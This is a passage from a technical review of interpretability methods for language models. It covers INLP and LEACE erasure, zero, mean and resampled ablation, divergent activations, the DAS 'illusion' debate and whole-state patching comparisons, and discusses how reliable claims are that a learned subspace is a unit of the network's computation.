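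For Dyck, the evidence is much better at 32 directions than at 100. Removing the first 32 INLP directions lowered the transformer's performance by 0.829, compared with 0.038 for 32 random directions. At 100 directions, the drops were 0.932 and 0.586, so much of the damage could be general.

The same issue arose in *Amnesic Probing*, where Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced a method of that name to find out which grammatical information a language model uses. They used INLP to erase a property from the last layer of BERT, then measured how well the model still predicted words. A probe could identify the start of a phrase 85 per cent of the time, but erasing this information barely changed word prediction accuracy (94.0 per cent before, 94.2 after).

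*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of this study, comparing INLP with LEACE and mean projection. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's mean and the mean of the others. The intact model predicted 94.1 per cent of words correctly.

| Erased property | INLP | As many random directions | Mean projection | As many random directions |
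|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% (779) | 4.7% | 79.5% (41) | 94.0% |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% (765) | 4.9% | 65.4% (45) | 93.9% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0% (240) | 90.2% | 86.9% (12) | 94.1% |

(The numbers of directions are in brackets. The layer has 768 dimensions, so the 779 directions must overlap.)

For the first two properties, INLP did less damage than random directions, so its results are no evidence that BERT uses either property. Mean projection's results are much clearer because, although its effects are smaller, removing the same number of random directions has almost no effect. These figures come from single runs, and INLP is sensitive to chance. In the original study, INLP needed 585 directions for fine parts of speech. Removing them left accuracy at 5 per cent, while removing as many random directions left it at 56 per cent.

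### Activations the network never produces

Matching the number of directions does not fully solve the problem, because even a small intervention can create an unnatural activation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call this divergence in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They prove that swapping coordinates between natural activations always produces another natural activation only if the natural set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. The only convex shapes with this property are boxes aligned with the axes.

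Some divergence is harmless. Later layers may ignore the direction in which the activation has moved, so that f(h + v) = f(h), where h is the original activation, v is the displacement, and f is the rest of the network. Or they may respond only to a coordinate's sign. An intervention can then produce a combination of values that never occurs naturally, and the later layers will still respond normally.

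They call divergence pernicious if it activates a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In one of their examples, a small network has a hidden unit that stays at zero for every natural activation in classes A and B. Adding the difference between the class means to an activation from class B changes the decision to A, as predicted, but only by activating that unit. The result is therefore no evidence of how the network normally recognises A. In an extended version of the network, the same edit gives the expected answer in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, so testing in only some contexts can miss the problem.

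Another of their examples shows how this can affect ablations. The output is h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and the decision depends on its sign. In natural activations h₁ always equals h₂, so they cancel. For the activation (3, 3, 1, 1), the output is 1. Setting h₁ to zero changes the output to −2 and reverses the decision, while setting h₂ alone or both to zero leaves the decision unchanged. An experimenter who measured accuracy would find a sub-additive interaction between two coordinates that normally have no influence on the output. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models, though it could arise if the activations vary in only a few dimensions.

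Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. Researchers can ignore how an edit disables a behaviour if they only want to know whether it does, but not if they claim that the subspace is a unit of the network's normal computation.

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training. For each interchange, they average natural activations that have the values the edited state should represent. The penalty grows with the distance and the angle between the edited state and this average. On the price task that Wu and colleagues used for boundless DAS, a small weight on the penalty moved the edited activations closer to natural ones without reducing interchange accuracy. In an artificial task, training on a version of the penalty alone cut the measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned subspace transferred better to classes outside the training set.

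The penalty lowers all divergence without distinguishing harmless from harmful divergence, and a small displacement can still activate a silent unit. It also suits interchanges better than ablations, because an interchange has a natural target, such as the average activation for plural subjects. When an ablation removes number, there is no natural input from which to estimate what the activation should be.

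### Zero, mean and resampled values

The replacement value affects how far an ablation moves the activation. If a coordinate has mean m and variance σ², the average squared shift is σ² + m² for zero ablation, σ² for mean ablation and 2σ² for resampling the value from another input. Mean ablation moves the activation least on average. Zero ablation can move it much further if the mean is far from zero, as it often is in GPT-2. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation so disruptive that a working submodel had to keep more components than under mean ablation.

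Mean ablation can produce an unnatural result even though it makes the smallest shift. If the activations lie on a ring, like those for days of the week, their mean is at the centre, where there are no activations. Resampling the whole subspace from one input gives a point on the ring, but that point may not fit the rest of the activation.

This difference can reverse the sign of an interaction. The earlier circle of radius 1 is an example, with the length of the projected activation as the output.

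| Reference value | Single effect | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (here also zero) | 0.363 | 1 | +0.273 |
| Both coordinates from one other input | 0.042 | 0 | −0.084 |
| Each coordinate from a different input | 0.042 | 0.042 | −0.042 |

Every natural activation has length 1, so the output varies only when an experimenter intervenes. The large positive interaction comes from moving the activation to the centre. This interaction remains under every change of basis and the usual changes of output scale, but not under a change of reference value. The results in the table also depend on whether all the resampled coordinates come from the same input, so "resampled" alone is an incomplete description.

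In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish deletion, which removes information about the input, from spoofing, which inserts false or contradictory information. To estimate how much of an ablation's effect comes from spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. A constant carries no information about the current input, so any extra damage from another replacement that also carries none must come from spoofing.

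For the median component of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, ablation with the best constant did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation. So for a typical attention head or MLP layer, spoofing caused at least two thirds of the measured effect, even with mean ablation, the least damaging of the three usual methods. Nobody has shown that spoofing's share is as high for directions in a learned subspace. If it is, many measured interactions could mainly reflect how the network responds to false information.

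### Controls

An experimenter can check for these problems, but each control excludes only some of them.

Refitting a probe after an ablation shows whether linearly readable information has survived. A test for an interaction needs this check after ablating each direction alone and after ablating them all together. If the variable remains fully readable until the last direction is removed, duplicated information can explain the super-additive result.

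When random subspaces of the same dimension are the control for an interaction, the control should include ablating the random directions separately as well as together, because the joint effect alone does not show whether their combined effect also exceeds the sum of their separate effects.

The random directions should also match the learned ones in variance, because ablating a direction shifts the activations more when they vary more along it. *Refit the Probe* drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 whose variance was closest to that of the probe's direction. Ablating these removed at most 0.004 of above-chance accuracy in all 32 cases, so the size of the shift cannot explain the larger effects of the probe directions.

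Ablating a low-variance direction can make it look unimportant even if the model needs it. In the pretrained Mamba on Parity, the probe's direction had no more variance than an average random one, and ablating it reduced performance by only 0.02 per cent. The ablation barely changed the activation, so the result shows little about whether the model needs the direction. Any small effect from a single ablation could have this explanation, which is a good reason to report how much each ablation changes the activation.

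Testing the model on unrelated tasks helps to rule out general damage, as it did for Claude's character-count subspace. These tasks need to be about as fragile as the main one, since a model may still do well on an easy task after severe damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the model the erased property as an explicit label and retrained the output layer. In the later replication, this raised word accuracy to 87 per cent after INLP had erased grammatical relations and to 97 per cent after mean projection, so INLP had evidently destroyed something else as well. However, retraining changes the network, so even a full recovery does not show that the original network used the property in the same way.

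Comparing an ablation with an interchange is especially useful because an interchange can be checked for damage. If the source and base have the same value of the variable, the swap disturbs the activation but should not change the answer, so any drop in performance measures damage from the swap itself. If the values differ, the swap should produce one particular new answer, which general damage would rarely do. However, the swap can produce that answer through a dormant pathway, so this control does not settle whether the network normally works that way.

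*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison in BERT, on sentences whose verb must agree with a singular or plural subject. Separately trained probes measured completeness, meaning how fully an intervention changed the subject's encoded number, and selectivity, meaning how little it changed the encoded number of another noun. On scales from 0 to 1, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. A method that used INLP's classifiers to push the activation towards the opposite number scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity.

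They suggest that INLP scored badly because their probes had never seen an activation with no grammatical number. If so, the low score is partly an artifact of the measurement, which is a reason to refit the probe on the ablated activations. But the probes were also nonlinear, and INLP removes only what linear probes can find, so some information about number may have survived the ablation.

### Information that linear erasure leaves behind

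A network can use a variable that a linear probe cannot detect. In the plane that holds the bits A and B, the activations are (0, 0) and (1, 1) when the bits are equal, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) when they differ. Both pairs have the same mean, (½, ½), so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing about whether the bits are equal, and LEACE would remove no directions. Later layers can still compare the bits and get the right answer every time.

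In one Mamba trained on Parity in *Refit the Probe*, INLP needed only 23 directions to bring a new probe down to 51 per cent accuracy, close to chance, but ablating them did not harm the model at all. Parity may have survived in a nonlinear form. A refitted nonlinear probe is a sensible further check, but it can find only the kinds of encoding it is able to learn. *Refit the Probe* cites earlier work in which erasing a variable from one nonlinear classifier did not hide it from another. An experimenter can therefore show that information has survived an ablation, but can never fully show that it has been removed.

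## Whether the learned subspace is the network's own

Tests of unity start with a given subspace and measure how its parts work together. In DAS, gradient descent selects that subspace for its effect on the output. If DAS combines directions that the network does not normally use together, a test of unity mostly describes the combination DAS created.

### An effect from two directions that have none

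Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this can happen even with a single direction. They start from two directions along which a swap has no effect. The activation varies with the input along the first, a disconnected direction, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second, a dormant direction, but the activation has the same coordinate along it on all ordinary inputs, so a swap changes nothing. Swapping along the diagonal between the two can still change the output.

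Their toy network turns a number x into the state (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first coordinate is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant and the third carries the number. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The two states differ by 4/√2 along the diagonal (1, 1, 0)/√2, so swapping in the source's value along that direction adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state. The new state is (3, 2, 1), which gives an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, although the third coordinate is still 1.

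Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used DAS to look for one direction that represents whether the right name comes first or second in the sentence. They searched in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier circuit research had found to contribute little, and in the main state after that layer, which the name mover heads read. They measured the percentage fall in the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one.

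| What the swap copies | MLP in layer 8 | Main state after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part they do not read | 0% | 13.9% |

(For the main state, "later weights" means those of the three name movers, because the later layers together read every direction.)

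Copying the whole MLP activation makes the model slightly more confident in its original answer, but copying only one direction of it removes almost half of the logit difference. Most of this effect disappears without the part of the direction that nothing reads. By contrast, the effect of the direction in the main state barely depends on its unread part. That direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the names, and the S-inhibition heads write to it.

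An MLP has many disconnected directions that training can use. In GPT-2 small, the MLP's output weights map 3,072 dimensions to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions don't affect the output. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they still found a direction with an even larger effect. The problem was slightly stronger with 100-dimensional subspaces than with single directions.

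### Whether such an effect is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that removing the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output can make a good direction fail too. In the toy network, the third coordinate carries the number. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does affect it. Swapping with only the second vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

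This calculation puts a vector of length 0.45 into a formula meant for vectors of length one. Wu and colleagues note that the original test rescales the vector. Rescaling removes the loss, although they expect it to make the loss worse. With the vector rescaled to (0, 0.894, 0.447), the swap gives exactly 5. The illusory diagonal leaves the same vector after rescaling, because this network's output depends on only one direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

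They are right, more generally, that a learned direction is not necessarily an artifact just because part of it has no effect on the next layer. Activations vary with the input in many directions, and there is no reason for these to exclude the directions that do not affect the next layer.

Wu and colleagues also note that swapping the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, although GPT-2 gets 91.6 per cent of these sentences right. They would call this a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference because several components often contribute to one signal, and a component that supplies half of it matters even if it cannot change the answer alone. They also found directions in GPT-2 XL that did change answers, for example from "Paris" to "Rome" for the location of the Eiffel Tower. Removing the unread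 part of these directions again eliminated the effect, and swapping the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

A deeper disagreement is about what the network contains. The MLP could contain two directions that both encode the name's position and normally cancel out, in which case the learned direction would separate them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent, but doubt it because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such cancelling pairs. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as evidence of hidden causal structure. On either reading, the MLP as a whole does not pass this information to the output. Intervening on the direction can control the model, but that is poor evidence that the network uses it as a unit on ordinary inputs.

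### How a part can exceed the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026), Tanyel and Ayvaz study a more general version of the problem. On CausalGym, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of whole-state patching, even though the whole state contains the learned subspace. They compare every learned effect with that of whole-state patching, which copies only what the network computed from the source. The output depends on the input only through the network's final state, called the readout, so copying all of that state gives the same output as running the network on the source input.

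To first order, the effects of perpendicular parts sum to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. This happens in their two-dimensional example, where the states differ by Δ = (1, 0) and the output's gradient is w = (1, 1). Copying the whole state has an effect of 1, while copying along each of the two directions of the rotated basis has effects of 1.207 and −0.207, respectively.

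The first of these directions lies halfway between Δ and w, at about (0.924, 0.383). The states differ by 0.924 along it, so the swap adds (0.854, 0.354) to the base state. This changes the first coordinate slightly less than the real change does, and it also shifts the second coordinate, which the inputs never change. Swapping along the perpendicular direction cancels that shift, so the perpendicular direction is not a separate mechanism that opposes the first direction.

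The matrix M explains why training favours such directions. The mean effect of a single direction, dᵀMd, is largest for M's top eigenvector, where it equals the top eigenvalue, λ₁. The whole-state effect, tr M, is the sum of all the eigenvalues, so the top eigenvector's effect exceeds it whenever the other eigenvalues have a negative sum. An objective that always rewards a larger effect favours this eigenvector, whether or not the network stores the variable there. Cross-entropy has nearly the same result because it keeps rewarding a higher probability for the source's answer even after the swap has matched the effect of whole-state patching.

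If the output reads the same direction for every pair of inputs, the largest excess depends on one angle:

λ₁ / (whole-state effect) = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

θ is the angle between the direction the output depends on and the average change in the state. At 45 degrees the ratio is 1.207, as in the example. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the readout on tasks with two possible answers, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. At 90 degrees, copying the whole state has no effect, but copying only along the halfway direction still does. The halfway direction then combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one, so an inflated effect and the supposed illusion can come from the same geometry at different angles.

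### Changing only the objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, which gave 1,168 usable combinations of task and model at the readout. In 1,124 of them, a single direction had a reliably larger effect than the whole state. DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded the whole-state effect in 1,096 of these, and its median effect ranged across models from 1.64 to 3.00 times the whole-state effect.

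They then trained DAS from the same starting directions with a squared error that penalises any difference from the whole-state effect. The median result was within 3 per cent of that effect. Training DAS to match the source run's next-token probabilities instead gave medians between 0.91 and 1.06 times the whole-state effect. The network, inputs and starting directions were the same in each comparison, so the objective explains most of the excess.

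Of the 28 exceptions, 27 are grammatical tasks in which the original answer is always "ever", which the models give a probability of only about 0.003 to 0.006. Lowering the score of "ever" further would increase the measured effect but would barely reduce the cross-entropy. The other exception is a sentiment task in a small model, where one of the three training runs lagged behind the others.

DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites tested in six of the smaller models. Each site is a region of the sentence at one layer for one task. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, either alone or when the best other region of the same layer was also patched. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4 per cent of the effect of replacing the entire input.

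Much of the excess inside the network arises because the learned direction makes later tokens attend more to the edited site. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B classified a movie review containing the words "I cherished it". Copying the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 moved the answer by about 10 per cent of the full effect of changing the review, while copying the DAS direction moved it by 86 per cent. Holding later attention patterns fixed removed 89 per cent of the DAS effect. Across all sites, fixing these patterns removed 58 per cent of the excess but only 10 per cent of the whole-state effect.

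At these sites, the target for the squared error had to be the whole-state effect of the same site. The learned effects then followed that target closely, with a slope of 0.91. Using the full effect of changing the input as the target did not solve the problem, because most of these sites normally produce only part of that effect.

Success on new inputs and agreement between training runs are both weak evidence that a learned subspace is the network's own. Testing on new inputs removes effects that depend on particular names or sentences, but an inflated direction can work equally well on new inputs. In the indirect-object task with two names, DAS still exceeded the whole state on new sentence templates in all 13 models tested. The three training runs from different starting points had a median cosine similarity of 0.979 after one pass through the data and 0.995 after ten, as expected if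 the objective leads them all to the same eigenvector.

### Idle dimensions

The results for larger subspaces are the most direct evidence on whether a subspace acts as one unit. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained subspaces of 2, 4, 16 and 64 dimensions at the readout. In the thirteen models that do not cap their output scores, the median effect of cross-entropy DAS on tasks with two possible answers was between 0.97 and 1.01 times its effect with one dimension. The 64-dimensional subspaces contained most of the top eigenvector, and their other dimensions added no effect.

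With one shared readout direction, M has at most one positive eigenvalue and one negative one, and the rest are zero. Once a subspace contains the top eigenvector, its other dimensions cannot increase the effect. A trained 64-dimensional subspace with a strong effect could therefore have one dimension that produces the effect and 63 that contribute nothing. Most of the learned dimensions may then reflect the size the experimenter chose rather than how the network represents the variable.

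The basis that training returns can hide the idle dimensions. Suppose all of the effect comes from one direction q, and each of 64 basis directions makes the same angle with q. Each basis direction then has 1/64 of the total effect to first order, so the subspace appears to have 64 equal contributors. Rotating the basis so that its first direction is q gives one contributor and 63 dimensions with no effect. An experimenter can find this basis by computing the eigenvectors of VᵀMV, the part of M that lies inside the subspace.

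Tasks with more possible answers can need more dimensions. In the indirect-object task with twenty names, different pairs of names require different readout directions. One dimension reached a median of 0.15 to 0.23 times the whole-state effect, depending on the model, while 16 dimensions reached between 1.13 and 1.60 times that effect across individual cases. Other tasks with more than two answers gained almost nothing from going from one dimension to 16, even though the theory predicted gains on the test inputs. The directions responsible for the predicted gains did not carry over from the training inputs.

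The study trained larger subspaces only at the readout, so we can't assume that most dimensions are idle in every learned subspace. Gemma's subspace for numbers, for example, needed more than 16 dimensions in some conditions. A rank sweep is still a useful check, as long as it reports effects as well as accuracy and compares both with whole-state patching.

### Idle and opposing directions in an ablation table

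Four small examples show what these possibilities would look like if someone ablated two directions separately and together. The opposing directions come from the two-dimensional example. The dormant pathway example uses the toy network with an input of 1 and a reference of zero, and its two directions are the diagonal (1, 1, 0)/√2 and the perpendicular (1, −1, 0)/√2.

| Case | Ablate first | Ablate second | Ablate both | Interaction | Leave-one-out effect of second |
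|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second is idle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second opposes first | 1.207 | −0.207 | 1 | 0 | −0.207 |
| Dormant pathway | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Either is sufficient | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 |

The effects are exactly additive in the first three cases, but this does not establish two separate contributions, contrary to the interaction view. An idle direction contributes nothing, and the opposing pair is a single variable described in a tilted basis. In the dormant pathway, the first direction seems to account for the entire output, although ablating the whole plane that contains it does no damage.

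An idle direction and a redundant one both have a single effect of zero. The leave-one-out effect distinguishes them, because removing a redundant direction has an effect once its substitute is also removed. This assumes that the activation varies enough along the idle direction for ablating it to be a real test.

A negative single effect could also come from a real suppressor, like the negative name movers. Plotting the activations within the subspace helps distinguish a real suppressor from an effect of the chosen basis. In the two-dimensional example, the activations all lie along one line, and the negative effect disappears when the basis follows that line. A real suppressor is more plausible if the activations vary independently in both directions and one direction consistently lowers the output.

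A subspace trained for the largest effect should contain few opposing directions, because leaving them out increases the effect. Those directions are more likely to be in the rest of the activation, where ablating only the learned subspace would miss them. The table therefore also needs the effect of ablating the whole activation at that site. If ablating the subspace alone has a larger effect, the rest of the activation was counteracting the subspace's effect on the output.

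### What whole-state patching cannot settle

Comparing the effect of patching a learned direction with that of patching the whole state tests only the size of the effect, so it can miss a direction that has the right effect for the wrong reason. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, patching the illusory diagonal changes the output by exactly as much as patching the whole state. But patching the direction they validated in the main state of GPT-2 has a larger effect than patching the whole state, at 140.7 per cent against 123.6. Accordingly, when a direction's effect exceeds that of the whole state, Tanyel and Ayvaz do not count the extra effect as evidence, but they do not conclude that the direction is wrong either.

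Whole-state patching also measures only a net effect. If two parts of a state carry the same variable but their effects cancel, the measured effect is zero, as it would be if neither part mattered. Evidence about which components write to a direction and which read from it can help distinguish these cases. Makelov and colleagues had this kind of evidence for the main-state direction because others had already worked out much of the circuit, but there is no such evidence for most learned subspaces.

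The right reference for ablation is less clear. With resampled values, whole-state patching from the same source input gives a fair comparison. With a zero or mean value, the comparison would be an ablation of the whole state, which may push the network far outside its normal range. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only interchanges, so they leave this question open. Even a small edit can produce an abnormal state. The change DAS makes is never larger than the real difference between source and base, but it can still activate a normally dormant pathway. The penalty Grant and colleagues add to DAS training reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

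### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS allows only rotations of the activation space. The general theory of causal abstraction does not require this, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction the theory becomes uninformative. If any invertible function can translate between the network's states and the algorithm's variables, then every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that meets these assumptions:

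- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs always produce different states at every layer.
- At every layer, there is some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network's neurons can be divided into groups that follow the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest why this works. If every input has its own state, a sufficiently complicated function can identify the input from the state and compute the algorithm's answer after a swap. It can then output a state that produces that answer, so the function itself performs the computation that the researcher hoped to find in the network.

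Sutter and colleagues also trained nonlinear maps on networks with random weights, which the theorem does not cover because they do not solve the task. The maps reached over 80 per cent interchange accuracy on the task of matching two pairs of objects, and nearly perfect accuracy on the indirect-object task in untrained Pythia language models. The 410-million-parameter Pythia starts to learn the indirect-object task around training step 3,000, but the most complex map achieved almost perfect alignment at every step tested. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model.

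The theorem proves that a map exists, but it does not guarantee that training will find one that works on new inputs. One algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object, stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy under every kind of map tried. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear map was too small in this case.

If the map is unrestricted, asking whether a variable occupies one unit or several makes little sense, because the map could rearrange the same information either way. Requiring a linear map excludes the constructions in the proof, but it assumes that the network stores variables linearly, and it might store some differently. Linearity also does not prevent inflated effects, which can arise from a single direction.

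Running the same search on an untrained network helps show how much the search can achieve by itself. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) uses a linear subspace and reports only how far its results exceed those of random subspaces and of swaps that need no learned mechanism. These controls make a general fitting artifact less likely, but they do not show whether the trained network uses a particular site, so whole-state patching at that site is still needed for comparison.

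### A "truth" subspace that holds the prediction

Even if a subspace belongs to the network, it may encode a different variable from the one it is labelled with. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* applied DAS to three language models that judged whether arithmetic statements were correct. It found a subspace that seemed to represent arithmetic truth, because intervening on it could turn wrong judgements into right ones. On new examples, however, probes of the subspace predicted the model's own judgement perfectly but the true answer no better than chance. When the models reasoned step by step, their answers improved through computation that bypassed the subspace.

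A subspace that represents the model's judgement would pass many interchange tests for truth. If the model is right about both the source and the base, its judgement matches the truth, and copying either gives the same prediction. The two differ only on examples that the model gets wrong, so a test of the label "truth" needs such examples. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), a study of models that judge computer code, trains DAS only on programs that the model judges correctly. It treats success as evidence that the subspace controls the model's verdict, but not as evidence about whether the verdict is right.

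This problem concerns what the arithmetic subspace represents, and the subspace could still be one unit that carries the model's judgement. But a wrong label can lead to a wrong test of unity. An experimenter looking for parts of "truth" would vary the difficulty or type of the arithmetic, when the relevant parts might be a general tendency to answer yes and a response to the particular statement.

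The subspace may also mainly reflect how the network writes its answer. In *Beyond the Readout*, the learned subspaces for numbers overlapped strongly with the directions that the output layer uses to choose digits. For text addition at layer 43, the overlap was about 42 times that of random subspaces. *Beyond the Readout* therefore separately examined the 13 dimensions that the output layer cannot read. The pattern of distances between numbers there was still similar across text and images and across addition and subtraction, with a correlation of 0.765, compared with 0.545 for random subspaces of the same size. This supports a shared representation of numbers beyond the digit output, although much of the similarity is not specific to the learned subspace.

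A swap can also transfer the general context of a prompt instead of the intended variable. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this with attention heads rather than learned subspaces. Restoring one head's activation in Qwen repaired 82 per cent of the damage that ablating it had done to time arithmetic. Moving the activation into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209 when the source was an addition prompt, and by 1.338 when it was another subtraction prompt. The first increase therefore doesn't show that the head carries the operation.

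For a learned subspace, one such control is the same-value swap, which also reveals general damage. Another is a swap between inputs that share the answer but differ in the proposed variable. These controls can rule out only the alternatives that the experimenter has thought to distinguish from the proposed variable. If another variable matches the proposed one on every pair tested, scores from those pairs can't show which of the two the subspace carries.
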